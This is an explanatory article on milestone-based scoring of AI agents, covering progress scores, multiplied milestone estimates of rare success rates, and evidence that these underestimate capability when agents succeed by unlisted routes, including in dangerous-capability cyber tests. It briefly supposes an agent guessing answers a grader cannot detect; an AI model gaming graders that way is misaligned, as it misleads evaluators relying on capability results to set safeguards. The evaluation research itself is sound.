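# Milestone-Based Evaluation of AI Agents and the Valid Solutions It Can Miss

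## What milestones are and why evaluators use them

Milestone-based evaluation tests AI agents by giving credit for the intermediate steps of a task as well as for finishing it. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that prompts it repeatedly and lets it act, for example by running commands, browsing the web or moving through a simulated house. Agent tasks can take hundreds of steps, and most attempts at the hard ones fail. Evaluators who record only success or failure can end up with a score of zero for every attempt, so many also list the steps on the way to the goal and check how many the agent completes. Some also use the success rates of the steps to estimate how often the agent would finish the whole task. In both cases, the person who writes the list assumes the task will be done a certain way, and an agent may do it differently.

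### The parts of an agent test

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines several useful terms. A *task* is one test, which specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. Evaluators usually have the agent attempt the same task several times, because a model's output varies from run to run, and they call each attempt a *trial*. The *trajectory* is the complete record of a trial, including what the agent wrote, the actions it took, what its tools returned and the intermediate states. The *outcome* is the final answer or the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *grader* scores the trial. It is usually a program, but sometimes a second language model or a person, and it may examine the outcome, the trajectory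 or both.

A *milestone* is an intermediate result, chosen before the test, that a grader checks for. In many benchmarks (standard collections of tasks for comparing models), milestones are called subgoals or checkpoints. Evaluators often take milestones from a *reference solution*, a known working solution that also proves the task is possible.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, a benchmark with nine kinds of task, give an example that needs no technical knowledge. An agent in a text-only simulated household has to clean an egg and put it in the microwave. At each turn it reads a description of its surroundings and types a command such as "open fridge 1", and the simulator answers with a description of what changed. The task has four milestones:

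1. Open the fridge.
2. Take an egg from the fridge.
3. Clean the egg in the sink.
4. Put the egg in the microwave.

A program grades these household tasks by searching the simulator's replies for fixed patterns of words. In a similar task, putting a pencil on a desk, one pattern matches the reply that the agent has picked up a pencil. The last milestone is the simulator's own signal that the agent has reached the goal.

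From the milestones the grader computes a *progress score*, the share of them that the trial has reached. Opening the fridge moves the egg task from 0 to 0.25. For a task with K milestones, Ma and colleagues define the score after step t as

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where f is 1 if the state s after step i matches milestone g number k, and 0 if it does not. The maximum means that the score can rise during a trial and never fall. An agent that picks up the egg and later loses it keeps the credit.

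In a hypothetical Trial A, the agent searches drawers and cupboards until its turns run out and never opens the fridge. In Trial B, also hypothetical, it opens the fridge, takes an egg, washes it in the sink, puts it on the counter and says it has finished.

| | Fridge opened | Egg taken | Egg cleaned | Egg in microwave | Outcome | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | no | no | no | no | failure | 0/4 = 0 |
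| Trial B | yes | yes | yes | no | failure | 3/4 = 0.75 |

A grader that looks only at the outcome gives both trials zero. The progress score separates them.

Weighting milestones equally is the simplest way to compute such a score, but the choice of weights can change the result considerably. The KNOWS benchmark, which *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduced for agents that gather material from the web and turn it into finished documents, groups many small checks under each checkpoint and reports three partial scores. Suppose a trial has two checkpoints, and the agent passes both of the checks under one and four of the eight under the other. Counting only complete checkpoints gives 0.5, averaging the fraction passed within each checkpoint gives 0.75, and pooling all ten checks gives 0.6, because the larger checkpoint then weighs more.

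### Telling failed trials apart

The most common reason for using milestones is that some failed attempts get further than others. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) built *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. They found pass/fail scoring too coarse for tasks this long, because an agent that gets nowhere receives the same zero as one that completes most of the work but omits a last verification step. They therefore wrote about 27 checkpoints per task.

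The same problem appears when evaluators compare weak models. In AgentBoard, two small open models, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, finished 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks, a difference few people would rely on. Their average progress scores were 18.9% and 24.6%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that Mistral-7b is generally the better agent.

That conclusion depends on whether the progress score measures progress. To check, Ma and colleagues collected 60 trajectories for each of eight kinds of task. Four raters, who did not see the automatic score, judged how much progress each trajectory showed on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%. The correlation between the raters' average and the automatic score was above 0.95 on every kind of task. The raters had helped create the benchmark, so their judgments presumably relied on the same definition of progress as the score. Still, the result makes it unlikely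 that the score is arbitrary, at least on tasks as tidy as these.

### Finding where an agent gets stuck

Milestones also help developers locate a failure. *DataClawBench* (2026), a test of financial data analysis, uses a language model as the grader and gives it the reference solution, as an ordered list of steps, and the agent's trajectory. When the final answer is wrong, *DataClawBench* instructs the grader to identify the "break point", the earliest milestone that the agent did not reach. If many trials have the same break point, a developer knows where to look first.

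Sometimes the location of a failure changes what the failure means. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks that the model has to attack. One of these, called Cooling Tower, is about the technology that runs industrial equipment. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model did not complete it. The model had got stuck in sections about ordinary office IT, however, and so the institute declined to infer that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A bare "failed" would have invited exactly that inference. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

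Repeated checks during a trial show how an agent's progress changes over time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three hours on each of 77 technical tasks and ran the grader every 30 minutes. Of the runs that eventually solved their task, 42% did so only after the first hour. A one-hour test would have counted those runs as failures, although many of the agents were presumably still making progress. Repeated checks can also reveal regressions, such as an agent overwriting correct work, as long as the score is allowed to fall.

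### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Some tasks are so hard for current agents that evaluators may never see a success, even if the agent is capable of one. If an agent succeeds once in every 400 trials on average, there is a 78% chance that 100 trials will produce no successes. When each trial takes hours, running enough trials to see a success becomes impractical.

Low success rates matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for a task that poses significant risk. They examined a method that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed earlier that year. The method splits a task at its milestones and tests each stretch separately, starting the agent as if it had already completed the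 earlier ones. In the egg task, some trials would start with the egg already in the agent's hand and test only whether it can clean the egg.

An earlier account of the same work, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, shows the appeal of milestones with a two-part task. The agent passes each milestone one time in twenty, so it passes both one time in 400. If evaluators run 100 trials of the whole task, about 95 will fail at the first milestone, and only about five will give information about the second. If they instead run 100 trials of each half, the total work is roughly the same, and both rates are high enough to measure. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of the success rate on the whole task, called a *product estimate*.

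Evaluators still work this way. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes dangerous-capability tests that start agents from prepared states at ordered milestones, again because complete successes are rare. The paper's mathematical model requires the agent to pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues identify this requirement, the *ordered-milestone assumption*, in the original method too.

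### A share of steps is not a probability

Progress scores and success rates are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1 and usually appear as percentages. A progress score is the average share of steps completed, while a success rate is the probability of completing the task.

Suppose two agents each attempt the egg task eight times. One agent washes the egg every time and never puts it in the microwave. The other completes the task six times and twice fails to open the fridge. Both average a progress score of 0.75, but the first agent's success rate is 0% and the second's is 75%.

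The gap also appears in ordinary cases. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that has to make four independent repairs and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. On average it makes 80% of the repairs, but the probability that it makes all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With ten repairs, the average share would still be 80%, but the probability of completing them all would drop to about 11%.

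Published results show gaps of this kind on real tests:

| Test | Agent | Average progress | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step network attack | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 22 of 32 steps (69%) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps (50%) | none |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% of tasks |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 48.1% of tasks |

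On the last of these tests, a score of at least 0.95 counts as a success. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete attacks, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, with seven failed attempts that averaged about 18 steps each. Someone who knew only the average could not tell that three of the ten attempts succeeded. Opus 4.6 got through half the attack on average but never finished it.

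Li and colleagues argue that outcome-only scoring discards useful information, and their results support this. On 30 tasks in which agents had to rebuild a working program from examples of its behaviour, the average score across 15 models was 0.221 with pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Only the pass/fail score estimates how often an agent delivers a working program, but the partial-credit score is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether next month's model is getting closer.

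An error in either number can have practical consequences because developers and governments use capability tests to decide on safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model cannot be misused in a given way and therefore needs no mitigations. An underestimate of the model's capabilities would wrongly support that argument. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for judging whether a model could cause catastrophic risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AISI tracks cyber capabilities to help governments prepare.

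### What the egg list leaves open

Small changes to the kitchen can cause trouble for the four steps of the egg task, even though the steps look uncontroversial. Ma and colleagues reworded a few problems elsewhere in AgentBoard so that each goal had only one list of milestones, but they did not reword any of the household tasks.

If an egg is already on the counter, the agent can wash it and put it in the microwave without using the fridge. It would achieve the goal but miss the first two milestones on the list, so a score based on the share of milestones reached could count the task as only half done.

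Or suppose the agent washes the egg that was on the counter and then opens the fridge, perhaps to see whether there are more. Should the grader count opening the fridge if it happens later than the list specifies?

Guessing is a different problem, because a grader that checks only the answer cannot detect it. Suppose the task also asks which of three shelves in the fridge held the egg. An agent that guessed without looking would name the right shelf one time in three, and the grader could not distinguish it from an agent that looked.

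Finally, the agent might rinse the egg in a bowl of water. The egg is clean, but the grader is searching for a reply that mentions the sink. It is unclear whether the agent failed the step or the person who wrote the list didn't think of the bowl.

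## Estimating a success rate by multiplying milestones

The method that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2024 rests on a basic rule of probability. If an agent can finish a task only by passing milestones M₁, M₂ and so on up to Mₙ, in that order, its success rate on the whole task is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times P(M_3\mid M_2)\times\dots\times P(M_n\mid M_{n-1})$$

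The vertical bar means "given", so P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. Suppose an agent opens the fridge in 90% of its trials of the egg task. With the fridge open, it takes an egg 80% of the time. It cleans half of the eggs it takes and puts half of the cleaned eggs in the microwave. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18%.

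The DeepMind team used this product only when no run of the whole task had succeeded. This makes sense because a success rate counted from whole runs does not depend on which milestones someone chose.

### Stopping and restarting the agent

To estimate the first factor, evaluators start the agent at the beginning, stop each trial when it passes or fails the first milestone, and record the share that pass. For the second factor, they run a new batch of trials that start with the first milestone already complete, and stop each one when it passes or fails the second. They repeat this for each remaining milestone and multiply the shares.

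The DeepMind team took the starting states from a human-written reference solution, while Højmark and colleagues took them from the agent's own successes. They ran 100 trials up to the first milestone and saved each transcript, along with how many of its 30 allowed messages the agent had left. For each of the next 100 trials, they picked a successful transcript at random and let the agent continue from there with the remaining messages.

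A reference solution is available even for a milestone that the agent never passes. But it may be tidier than anything the agent would have produced, or hard for the agent to continue from. States sampled from the agent's own runs are typical of the agent, but there may be very few of them.

In one task that Højmark and colleagues tried, the estimate changed by a factor of 43 depending on which solution the second half started from. The agent had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again in light of the output. Only seven of the 100 trials passed the first milestone, all with solutions that looked poor, and continuing from those seven gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task. Restarting the second half from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%. In 100 whole runs, the agent passed both milestones once, which would be mildly surprising under either estimate and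 so doesn't show which was closer.

### What has to be true for the product to be right

Multiplying is valid because the chance that several things all happen always equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The estimate relies on assumptions when evaluators treat "passed every milestone in order" as the same as "succeeded", and when they measure the later factors from states they have prepared.

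Every milestone has to be necessary, because the product leaves out any success that skips one, such as a trial that uses the egg on the counter.

The milestones must also occur in a fixed order. P(M₃ | M₂) applies to an agent that has finished step two but not step three. If the agent can do step three first, it has more than one way to succeed, and the product covers only one of them. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of all the routes, but only if they know what the routes are. The ordered-milestone assumption is that every milestone is necessary and that their order is fixed. When Højmark and colleagues tested it, most of their estimates were too low.

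The grader has to notice when the agent passes each milestone, both to count the pass and to know when to stop the trial. If it misses one completion in ten at each of four milestones, the estimated success rate is multiplied by 0.9⁴, which cuts it by about a third. Højmark and colleagues addressed this by instructing the agent to submit its intermediate answers at set points. This made grading automatic but gave no credit for a correct result that the agent forgot to submit.

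Finally, the agent's chances after a milestone have to depend only on having reached it, and not on how the agent got there. Mathematicians call this a Markov property. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, write it down explicitly for a training method that rewards agents one milestone at a time:

$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{milestone state},\ \text{past}) \approx P(\text{future}\mid\text{milestone state})$$

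Wang and colleagues reason that once an agent has picked up an object, its success depends on what it does next, not on how it found the object. They use an "approximately equal" sign because this property weakens when resources carry over from one stretch to the next or when time is short. Both can happen in simple tasks. They allow 30 steps for a household task like the egg one, so an agent that finds its egg at step 27 has far less time to finish than one that finds it at step 5. Their training method still raised a small model's success rate on the longest household tasks from 53.5% to 92.9%. But the property only has to be roughly true for training to work, while any error in the approximation carries over into an estimate of a success rate.

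The size of that error depends on where the starting states come from. Suppose half of the trials that find an egg do so quickly and go on to finish 80% of the time, while the other half are slow and finish 20% of the time. The correct second factor is 50%. Starting from a reference solution's state with plenty of steps left would give 80%. Starting from a random sample of the states in which the agent itself found an egg, with the number of remaining steps saved, would give 50% on average, because the sample would on average include quick and slow trials in the right proportions. Sampling therefore corrects for the agent's history as long as the saved state includes everything that affects whether the agent finishes. It also adds noise, because a sample may happen to contain too many quick or slow trials.

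Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a hidden factor fixed at the start of a run decides every step. Suppose the agent finds a plan that gets it through both milestones in one run out of 20, and passes neither in the other 19. Fresh runs started at either milestone succeed one time in 20, so multiplying the two rates gives 1/400, but the true success rate is 1/20. If the plan is written in the transcript, restarting from a sampled success would preserve it and make the estimate correct, but restarting from a reference solution would not. The researchers use the term "transport assumption" for the idea that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, and they point out that the tests themselves never check it.

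Some tasks satisfy the Markov property almost by design. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a puzzle about moving disks, in which every step follows a known strategy. The correct position before each step is known, so the researchers could estimate the success rate per step by testing a random selection of steps, each from its correct starting position. Even in such tasks, a high success rate per step can give a low success rate overall. A rate of 99.9% per step gives 37% over 1,000 steps, and 99.8% gives 14%.

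### Two milestones at one in twenty

The method's benefit is clearest when all these conditions hold. In the two-part task from the previous section, the success rate is 1/20 at each milestone and 1/400, or 0.25%, overall. One evaluator runs 100 trials of the whole task, and another runs 100 trials of each half.

| | 100 whole-task trials | 100 trials of each half |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.25% | 0.25% |
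| Chance that the estimate is zero | 78% | 1.2% |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 percentage points | 0.16 percentage points |
| Variance | 0.0000249 | 0.0000026 |

Both estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions. But any single whole-task estimate from 100 trials will be poor, because it can only be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and the smallest value above zero is already four times the true rate.

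The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is about 9.6 times lower for the product. A simulation with ten million repetitions gave a ratio of 9.5. An evaluator running only whole-task trials would need about 960 of them to match the product's variance. The product is still far from precise, since its standard deviation is about two thirds of the rate being estimated.

### Why the variance falls

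The advantage is not special to these numbers. Let pᵢ be the true success rate at milestone i, p the product of all of them, and N the number of trials at each milestone. The observed share of passes at milestone i has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so the mean of its square is

$$p_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\,(p_i - p_i^2)$$

If the batches are independent, the mean of a product is the product of the means. The product estimate therefore has mean p, and the mean of its square comes from multiplying the expression above over all the milestones. Now define

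$$f(t) = \prod_{i}\left(p_i^2 + t\,(p_i - p_i^2)\right)$$

The variance of the product estimate is f(1/N) − p². At t = 0 the function equals p², and at t = 1 it equals p. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of powers of t with no negative coefficients, so for positive t the curve is either straight or bends upwards. Such a curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Between t = 0 and t = 1 this means

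$$f(1/N) \le p^2 + \frac{1}{N}\,(p - p^2)$$

and subtracting p² from both sides leaves

$$\text{variance of the product estimate} \le \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The right-hand side is exactly the variance of an estimate from N whole-task trials, so splitting the task never makes the variance worse.

Højmark and colleagues reach the same inequality with a first-order formula, p² times the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N. This formula omits the smaller terms that appear when the brackets are multiplied out, so it slightly understates the variance of the product estimate. For the example, it implies a 10.5-fold reduction instead of a 9.6-fold one, but the conclusion is the same.

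The proof requires the batches to be independent. Trials that start from a reference solution always meet this condition, but trials that start from sampled successes meet it only if all the successes are equally good places to start, which is the Markov property. Otherwise, a lucky first batch improves the results of the second, and the inequality may not hold.

The comparison also depends on how long each trial takes. If each half of the task takes an hour and every whole-task trial runs for two, both evaluators in the example use 200 hours. The second evaluator's total is only correct if each trial can be stopped after its half, including the trials that fail. An agent may fail a milestone without detecting it and carry on, so evaluators have to limit the number of actions per milestone or have a person watch.

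If whole-task trials can be stopped just as easily as soon as they fail the first milestone, about 95 of the 100 would end after an hour, and the whole batch would take about 105 hours. The first evaluator could then run about 190 trials in the 200 hours, and the advantage of the product estimate would drop from a factor of 9.6 to about 5.

### The first few milestones help most

Splitting the task into more milestones reduces the variance further, but by less each time. In the table, the true success rate is always 1/400, the milestones in each row are equally hard, and each milestone gets 100 trials. If each trial covers only its own stretch of the task, the total amount of work is the same in every row.

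| Milestones | Success rate at each | Standard deviation, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole task) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% |

In simulations over a range of success rates, the largest improvement again comes from going from no milestones to two, and eight do nearly as well as 16. The simulations also show that milestones help more as the true success rate falls.

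Adding milestones can reduce the variance of the estimate only to a certain limit. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) gives this limit for a closely related method. As the number of stages grows, the variance approaches −p² log(p)/n, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials at each stage. In this example, the limit is a standard deviation of about 25% of the true rate, and 16 milestones almost reach it.

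For a given number of stages, the variance is lowest when they are all equally hard. If the two milestones had success rates of 1/2 and 1/200 instead of 1/20 each, the success rate for the whole task would still be 1/400, but the variance would be only halved compared with estimating that rate from attempts at the whole task. If the agent always reached the first milestone, the variance would not improve. Evaluators seldom know in advance which stages will be hard, and they have to put milestones at the task's natural stopping points.

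### Subset simulation

Engineers and physicists have methods dating from the 1950s that estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into more likely stages. Højmark and colleagues describe one of these, subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, as closely related to the milestone method.

An engineer might want to know how likely an earthquake is to damage a building. A computer can simulate the building under randomly generated ground motion, but if damage is rare, most of the simulations will say little about it. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation*, apply the method to a six-storey steel frame. They count it as a failure if any storey shifts sideways, relative to the storey below, by more than 0.5% of its height. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

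1. Simulate a large number of random ground motions and record the largest shift in each.
2. Set a threshold that only the worst tenth exceed.
3. Make small random changes to the motions in that tenth, keeping only changes that leave the shift above the threshold, until there is a full batch again.
4. Set a higher threshold that only a tenth of the new batch exceed, and repeat until the threshold reaches 0.5%.
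5. Multiply the shares.

The arithmetic is the same as for an agent's milestones, but the ordered-milestone assumption is true here by definition, because a storey cannot shift by more than 0.5% without shifting by more than 0.4%. In an agent task, whoever wrote the list judged that an agent must reach each milestone before the next, and that judgement can be wrong.

Engineers can also choose where to put their thresholds. Zuev and colleagues calculate that it is best for about 20% of each batch to pass, and that anything from 10% to 30% is nearly as good. By that rule, a 1-in-400 event needs about four stages. For agents, adding more milestones kept helping, though only slightly. The results differ because each earthquake sample requires a full simulation at every stage, while an agent trial between two milestones covers only part of the task. If restoring an agent's environment at each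 milestone is slow or expensive, a few milestones may be best for agents too.

The approach of Højmark and colleagues handles starting states in a way that is closer to "fixed effort splitting", a related method described in *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021). Fixed effort splitting keeps the number of simulated paths constant by drawing each new batch at random from the survivors of the last. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies a similar design to network failures. Whenever a simulation reaches a new level, the researchers save everything needed to restart it there, and they note that the product is unbiased under ideal independent sampling.

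*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also applies a version of the idea to language models. Its stages are rising thresholds on a numerical score, so, as with the building, nothing can reach the last stage without passing the earlier ones.

In subset simulation, each new sample is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one, so 1,000 samples carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) reports that the resulting bias is small compared with the random scatter. Underestimating the scatter is a more serious problem. In one test by Zuev and colleagues, a calculation that treated the samples as independent put the uncertainty at 16% of the estimate, but the actual scatter across 50 repetitions of the whole procedure was 28%. Likewise, 100 agent trials that continue from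 the same seven transcripts are not independent, and treating them as if they were can understate the uncertainty.

### When every trial fails

If no trial passes some milestone, the simple product is zero, which is hardly credible for a dangerous capability. The DeepMind researchers avoided this with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about each milestone's success rate and updates it with the results. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the DeepMind team began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, ran ten trials per milestone, and reported an upper bound on the success rate of a complete trial, with a 97.5% probability that the true rate was lower. Zuev and colleagues had used the same prior for buildings. With this prior, if n of N trials pass a milestone, the average estimate of its success rate is (n + 1)/(N + 2), which is never zero.

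Two Gemini models failed all ten trials at each of the four milestones in the "Implement paper" task. The average estimate for each milestone is therefore 1/12, and multiplying the four gives a success rate of about 1 in 21,000 for the whole task. The reported upper limit was below 1 in 2,700, or 0.04%.

The failures alone do not justify such a low limit. With the same starting belief, ten failures on the whole task would give an upper limit of 28%, and even 40 would give 8.6%. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the agent must pass four milestones, each with an independent chance of failure. Adding milestones lowers the estimate even before any trials, from an average of 1/2 for the whole task with one milestone to 1/16 with four.

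## A direct test of the ordered-milestone assumption

A product estimate leaves out every success that skips a milestone or reaches the milestones in a different order. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues measured the effect of this omission on ten tasks. Agents completed most of these tasks often enough for the researchers to count the successes directly and compare the count with the estimate.

Four of the tasks are adapted from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. In one of these, "marathon pace", the agent calculates how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon. In "scavenger hunt", which the researchers wrote, the agent moves through a series of folders and has to solve a puzzle in each text file to reach the next one. The tasks have between two and eight milestones. The researchers chose tasks in which each step depends on the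 previous step's result, so the ordered-milestone assumption was more likely to hold here than in most real work.

GPT-3.5-turbo attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o attempted the other six. Both models are long out of date, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Grading the same trials twice

For each task, the researchers ran 100 whole trials. To calculate the product estimate, they also ran 100 trials per milestone, restarting the agent from its own earlier successes. Both sets of trials used the same prompt, which included instructions to submit intermediate answers at set points.

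They then graded each whole trial in two ways. Under ordered grading, a trial succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in order, then the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. An *off-list success* is a trial that failed under ordered grading but succeeded under outcome grading, such as one where the agent in the scavenger hunt never submitted its answer to the third puzzle but got the last one right.

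Every trial that passes ordered grading also passes outcome grading, so the outcome pass rate cannot be lower than the ordered pass rate, and the experiment could only show the size of the difference.

| Task | Milestones | Ordered success | Outcome success | Product estimate | Upper bound | Off-list successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 33 of 79 |
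| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 33 of 91 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 10 of 40 |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 22 of 95 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 10 of 48 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 5 of 25 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 2 of 29 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 4 of 76 |
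| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0 of 96 |

According to the method, there is a 97.5% probability that the true success rate is below the upper bound. Under ordered grading, the measured rate fell outside the method's interval on one task, "agent script". Under outcome grading, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, always above the upper bound. The product estimate was lower than the outcome rate on all ten tasks, by an average of 13.8 percentage points.

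### How many successes were off-list

The last column of the table is calculated from the published success rates and was not reported by the researchers. Over the ten tasks, 121 of the 582 successful trials, or 21%, were off-list. The share varied widely between tasks. It was 42% for the scavenger hunt, 36% for "freon volume", 23% for "food sales" and zero for "double then double".

In "double then double", the agent submits 1, then repeatedly doubles the number and submits the result. The milestones are the steps of the task itself, so there is hardly any other way to do it. The share was also low for the Collatz and Fibonacci tasks, in which the agent computes a number and uses it in the next computation. "Food sales" involves a range of operations on one data file, and an agent can presumably get some right without submitting the others correctly.

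The share of off-list successes did not rise with the number of milestones here. It was zero for the task with eight milestones and at least 20% for every task with two. The share seems to depend instead on whether the agent needs the earlier result.

Højmark and colleagues attribute off-list successes to steps that agents can reorder, steps they can skip or guess, approaches that nobody foresaw, and completed work that the grader does not recognise, but they do not report how many trials fall under each. In some of the 121 trials, the agent may have done everything as planned but forgotten to submit an intermediate answer. The instructions to submit answers may therefore have raised the off-list share, but they also steered agents towards the listed route, which would have lowered it.

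### Which misses could be chance

The measured success rates are estimates from 100 trials. A rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so some of the seven misses may be due to chance.

Two of them are very weak. The outcome rate was 76% against an upper bound of 75.3% for the Collatz task, and 25% against 23.2% for "marathon pace". Both differences are less than half a standard error. The Secret Santa task is less clear, with a difference of 8.2 points, or 1.6 standard errors. If its true success rate equaled the upper bound, 100 trials would produce 48 or more successes about 6% of the time.

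Chance cannot plausibly explain the results for "food sales", the scavenger hunt and "freon volume", where the outcome rate was between five and nine standard errors above the bound. The usual formula puts "agent script" only 1.6 standard errors above the bound, but that formula is unreliable for a count as small as its three successes. An exact calculation gives a 0.4% chance of three or more successes in 100 trials if the true rate were 0.3%. All four results are therefore clear misses, although the bound for "agent script" has a separate problem.

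Even a perfect method would sometimes miss in this comparison, because the upper bound accounts for random error in the product estimate but not in the 100 whole trials used to check it. If both are about equally noisy, the measured rate will exceed the bound about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%, or roughly once in ten tasks. The single miss under ordered grading is therefore what we would expect if the method works.

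A task can also avoid a miss by chance. A quarter of the successes on "debugging program" were off-list, but its product estimate was 36.4%, above the ordered rate of 30%, and this raised the upper bound enough to include the outcome rate.

A more serious limitation is that nine of the ten tasks had outcome success rates of 25% or more. The DeepMind team designed the method for tasks on which no whole trial had succeeded, and only "agent script" comes close to that. Højmark's team explained this by citing limited computing power and the high cost of measuring rare successes.

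The off-list share could be much higher on harder tasks. Suppose 5% of trials succeed through an unlisted shortcut, however hard the listed steps are. If another 20% succeed by the listed route, one success in five is off-list. If only 0.1% succeed by the listed route, 98% of successes are off-list, and the product estimate is about 50 times too low.

### What the product measures

There is a simple reason why the estimates matched the ordered rates so much better than the outcome rates. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find their way out of one building and into another, calculates the success rate of each stage from uninterrupted runs. Suppose that 100 runs start, 80 pass the first stage, 60 of those pass the second, and 46 of those pass the third. Multiplying the rates gives

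$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{60}{80}\times\frac{46}{60}=\frac{46}{100}$$

The intermediate counts cancel, so the product is the share of runs that passed every stage in order, whether or not the stages are independent.

Evaluators who restart the agent at each milestone are also estimating the ordered success rate. Their product estimate can differ from that rate only through chance or because restarting changes how the agent performs. On the ten tasks, the average absolute difference was 3.8 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 4.

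Most of the product estimate's error comes from counting only ordered successes as successes. Averaged over the ten tasks, the outcome rate was 58.2%, the ordered rate was 46.1%, and the product estimate was 44.4%. Off-list successes account for 12.1 of the 13.8 points between the outcome rate and the product estimate.

Running more trials would not fix this. With 10,000 trials per milestone in the scavenger hunt, the interval would be much narrower but still centred on the rate of ordered success, which is far below the 79% of trials that reached the right answer.

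### Starting points can push the estimate either way

Restarting can also cause large errors. For "Agent script", the program-editing task from the previous section, the estimate was 0.1% with the agent's own starting points and 4.3% with a human-written one.

The agent passed the first milestone in 7% of trials, so these estimates imply that it passed the second about 1% of the time when starting from its own poor solutions and about 60% of the time when starting from the human-written solution.

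One ordered success in 100 whole trials is too few to show which estimate was closer, but the two estimates are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong. The higher estimate is above even the measured outcome rate of 3%, and the lower one is far below it.

The researchers also found in preliminary experiments that reference solutions biased estimates upwards in some cases and downwards in others. A related experiment in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes it more plausible that better starting material could make an agent do worse. Agents had to find a hidden value on a simulated computer network, carry out eight further actions and then use the value again. Shao, Fang and colleagues inserted an accurate hint about which services used which communication protocol in some runs, and a message of the same length with no useful content in others.

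With the hint, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs, up from 65.5% without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, dropped from 98.9% to 79.1% when given the same hint. If a short, accurate hint can help one model and hinder another, evaluators can't assume that a human-written solution will affect every model the same way.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues still cited it as evidence that milestone estimates can be too low, but they did not rerun it.

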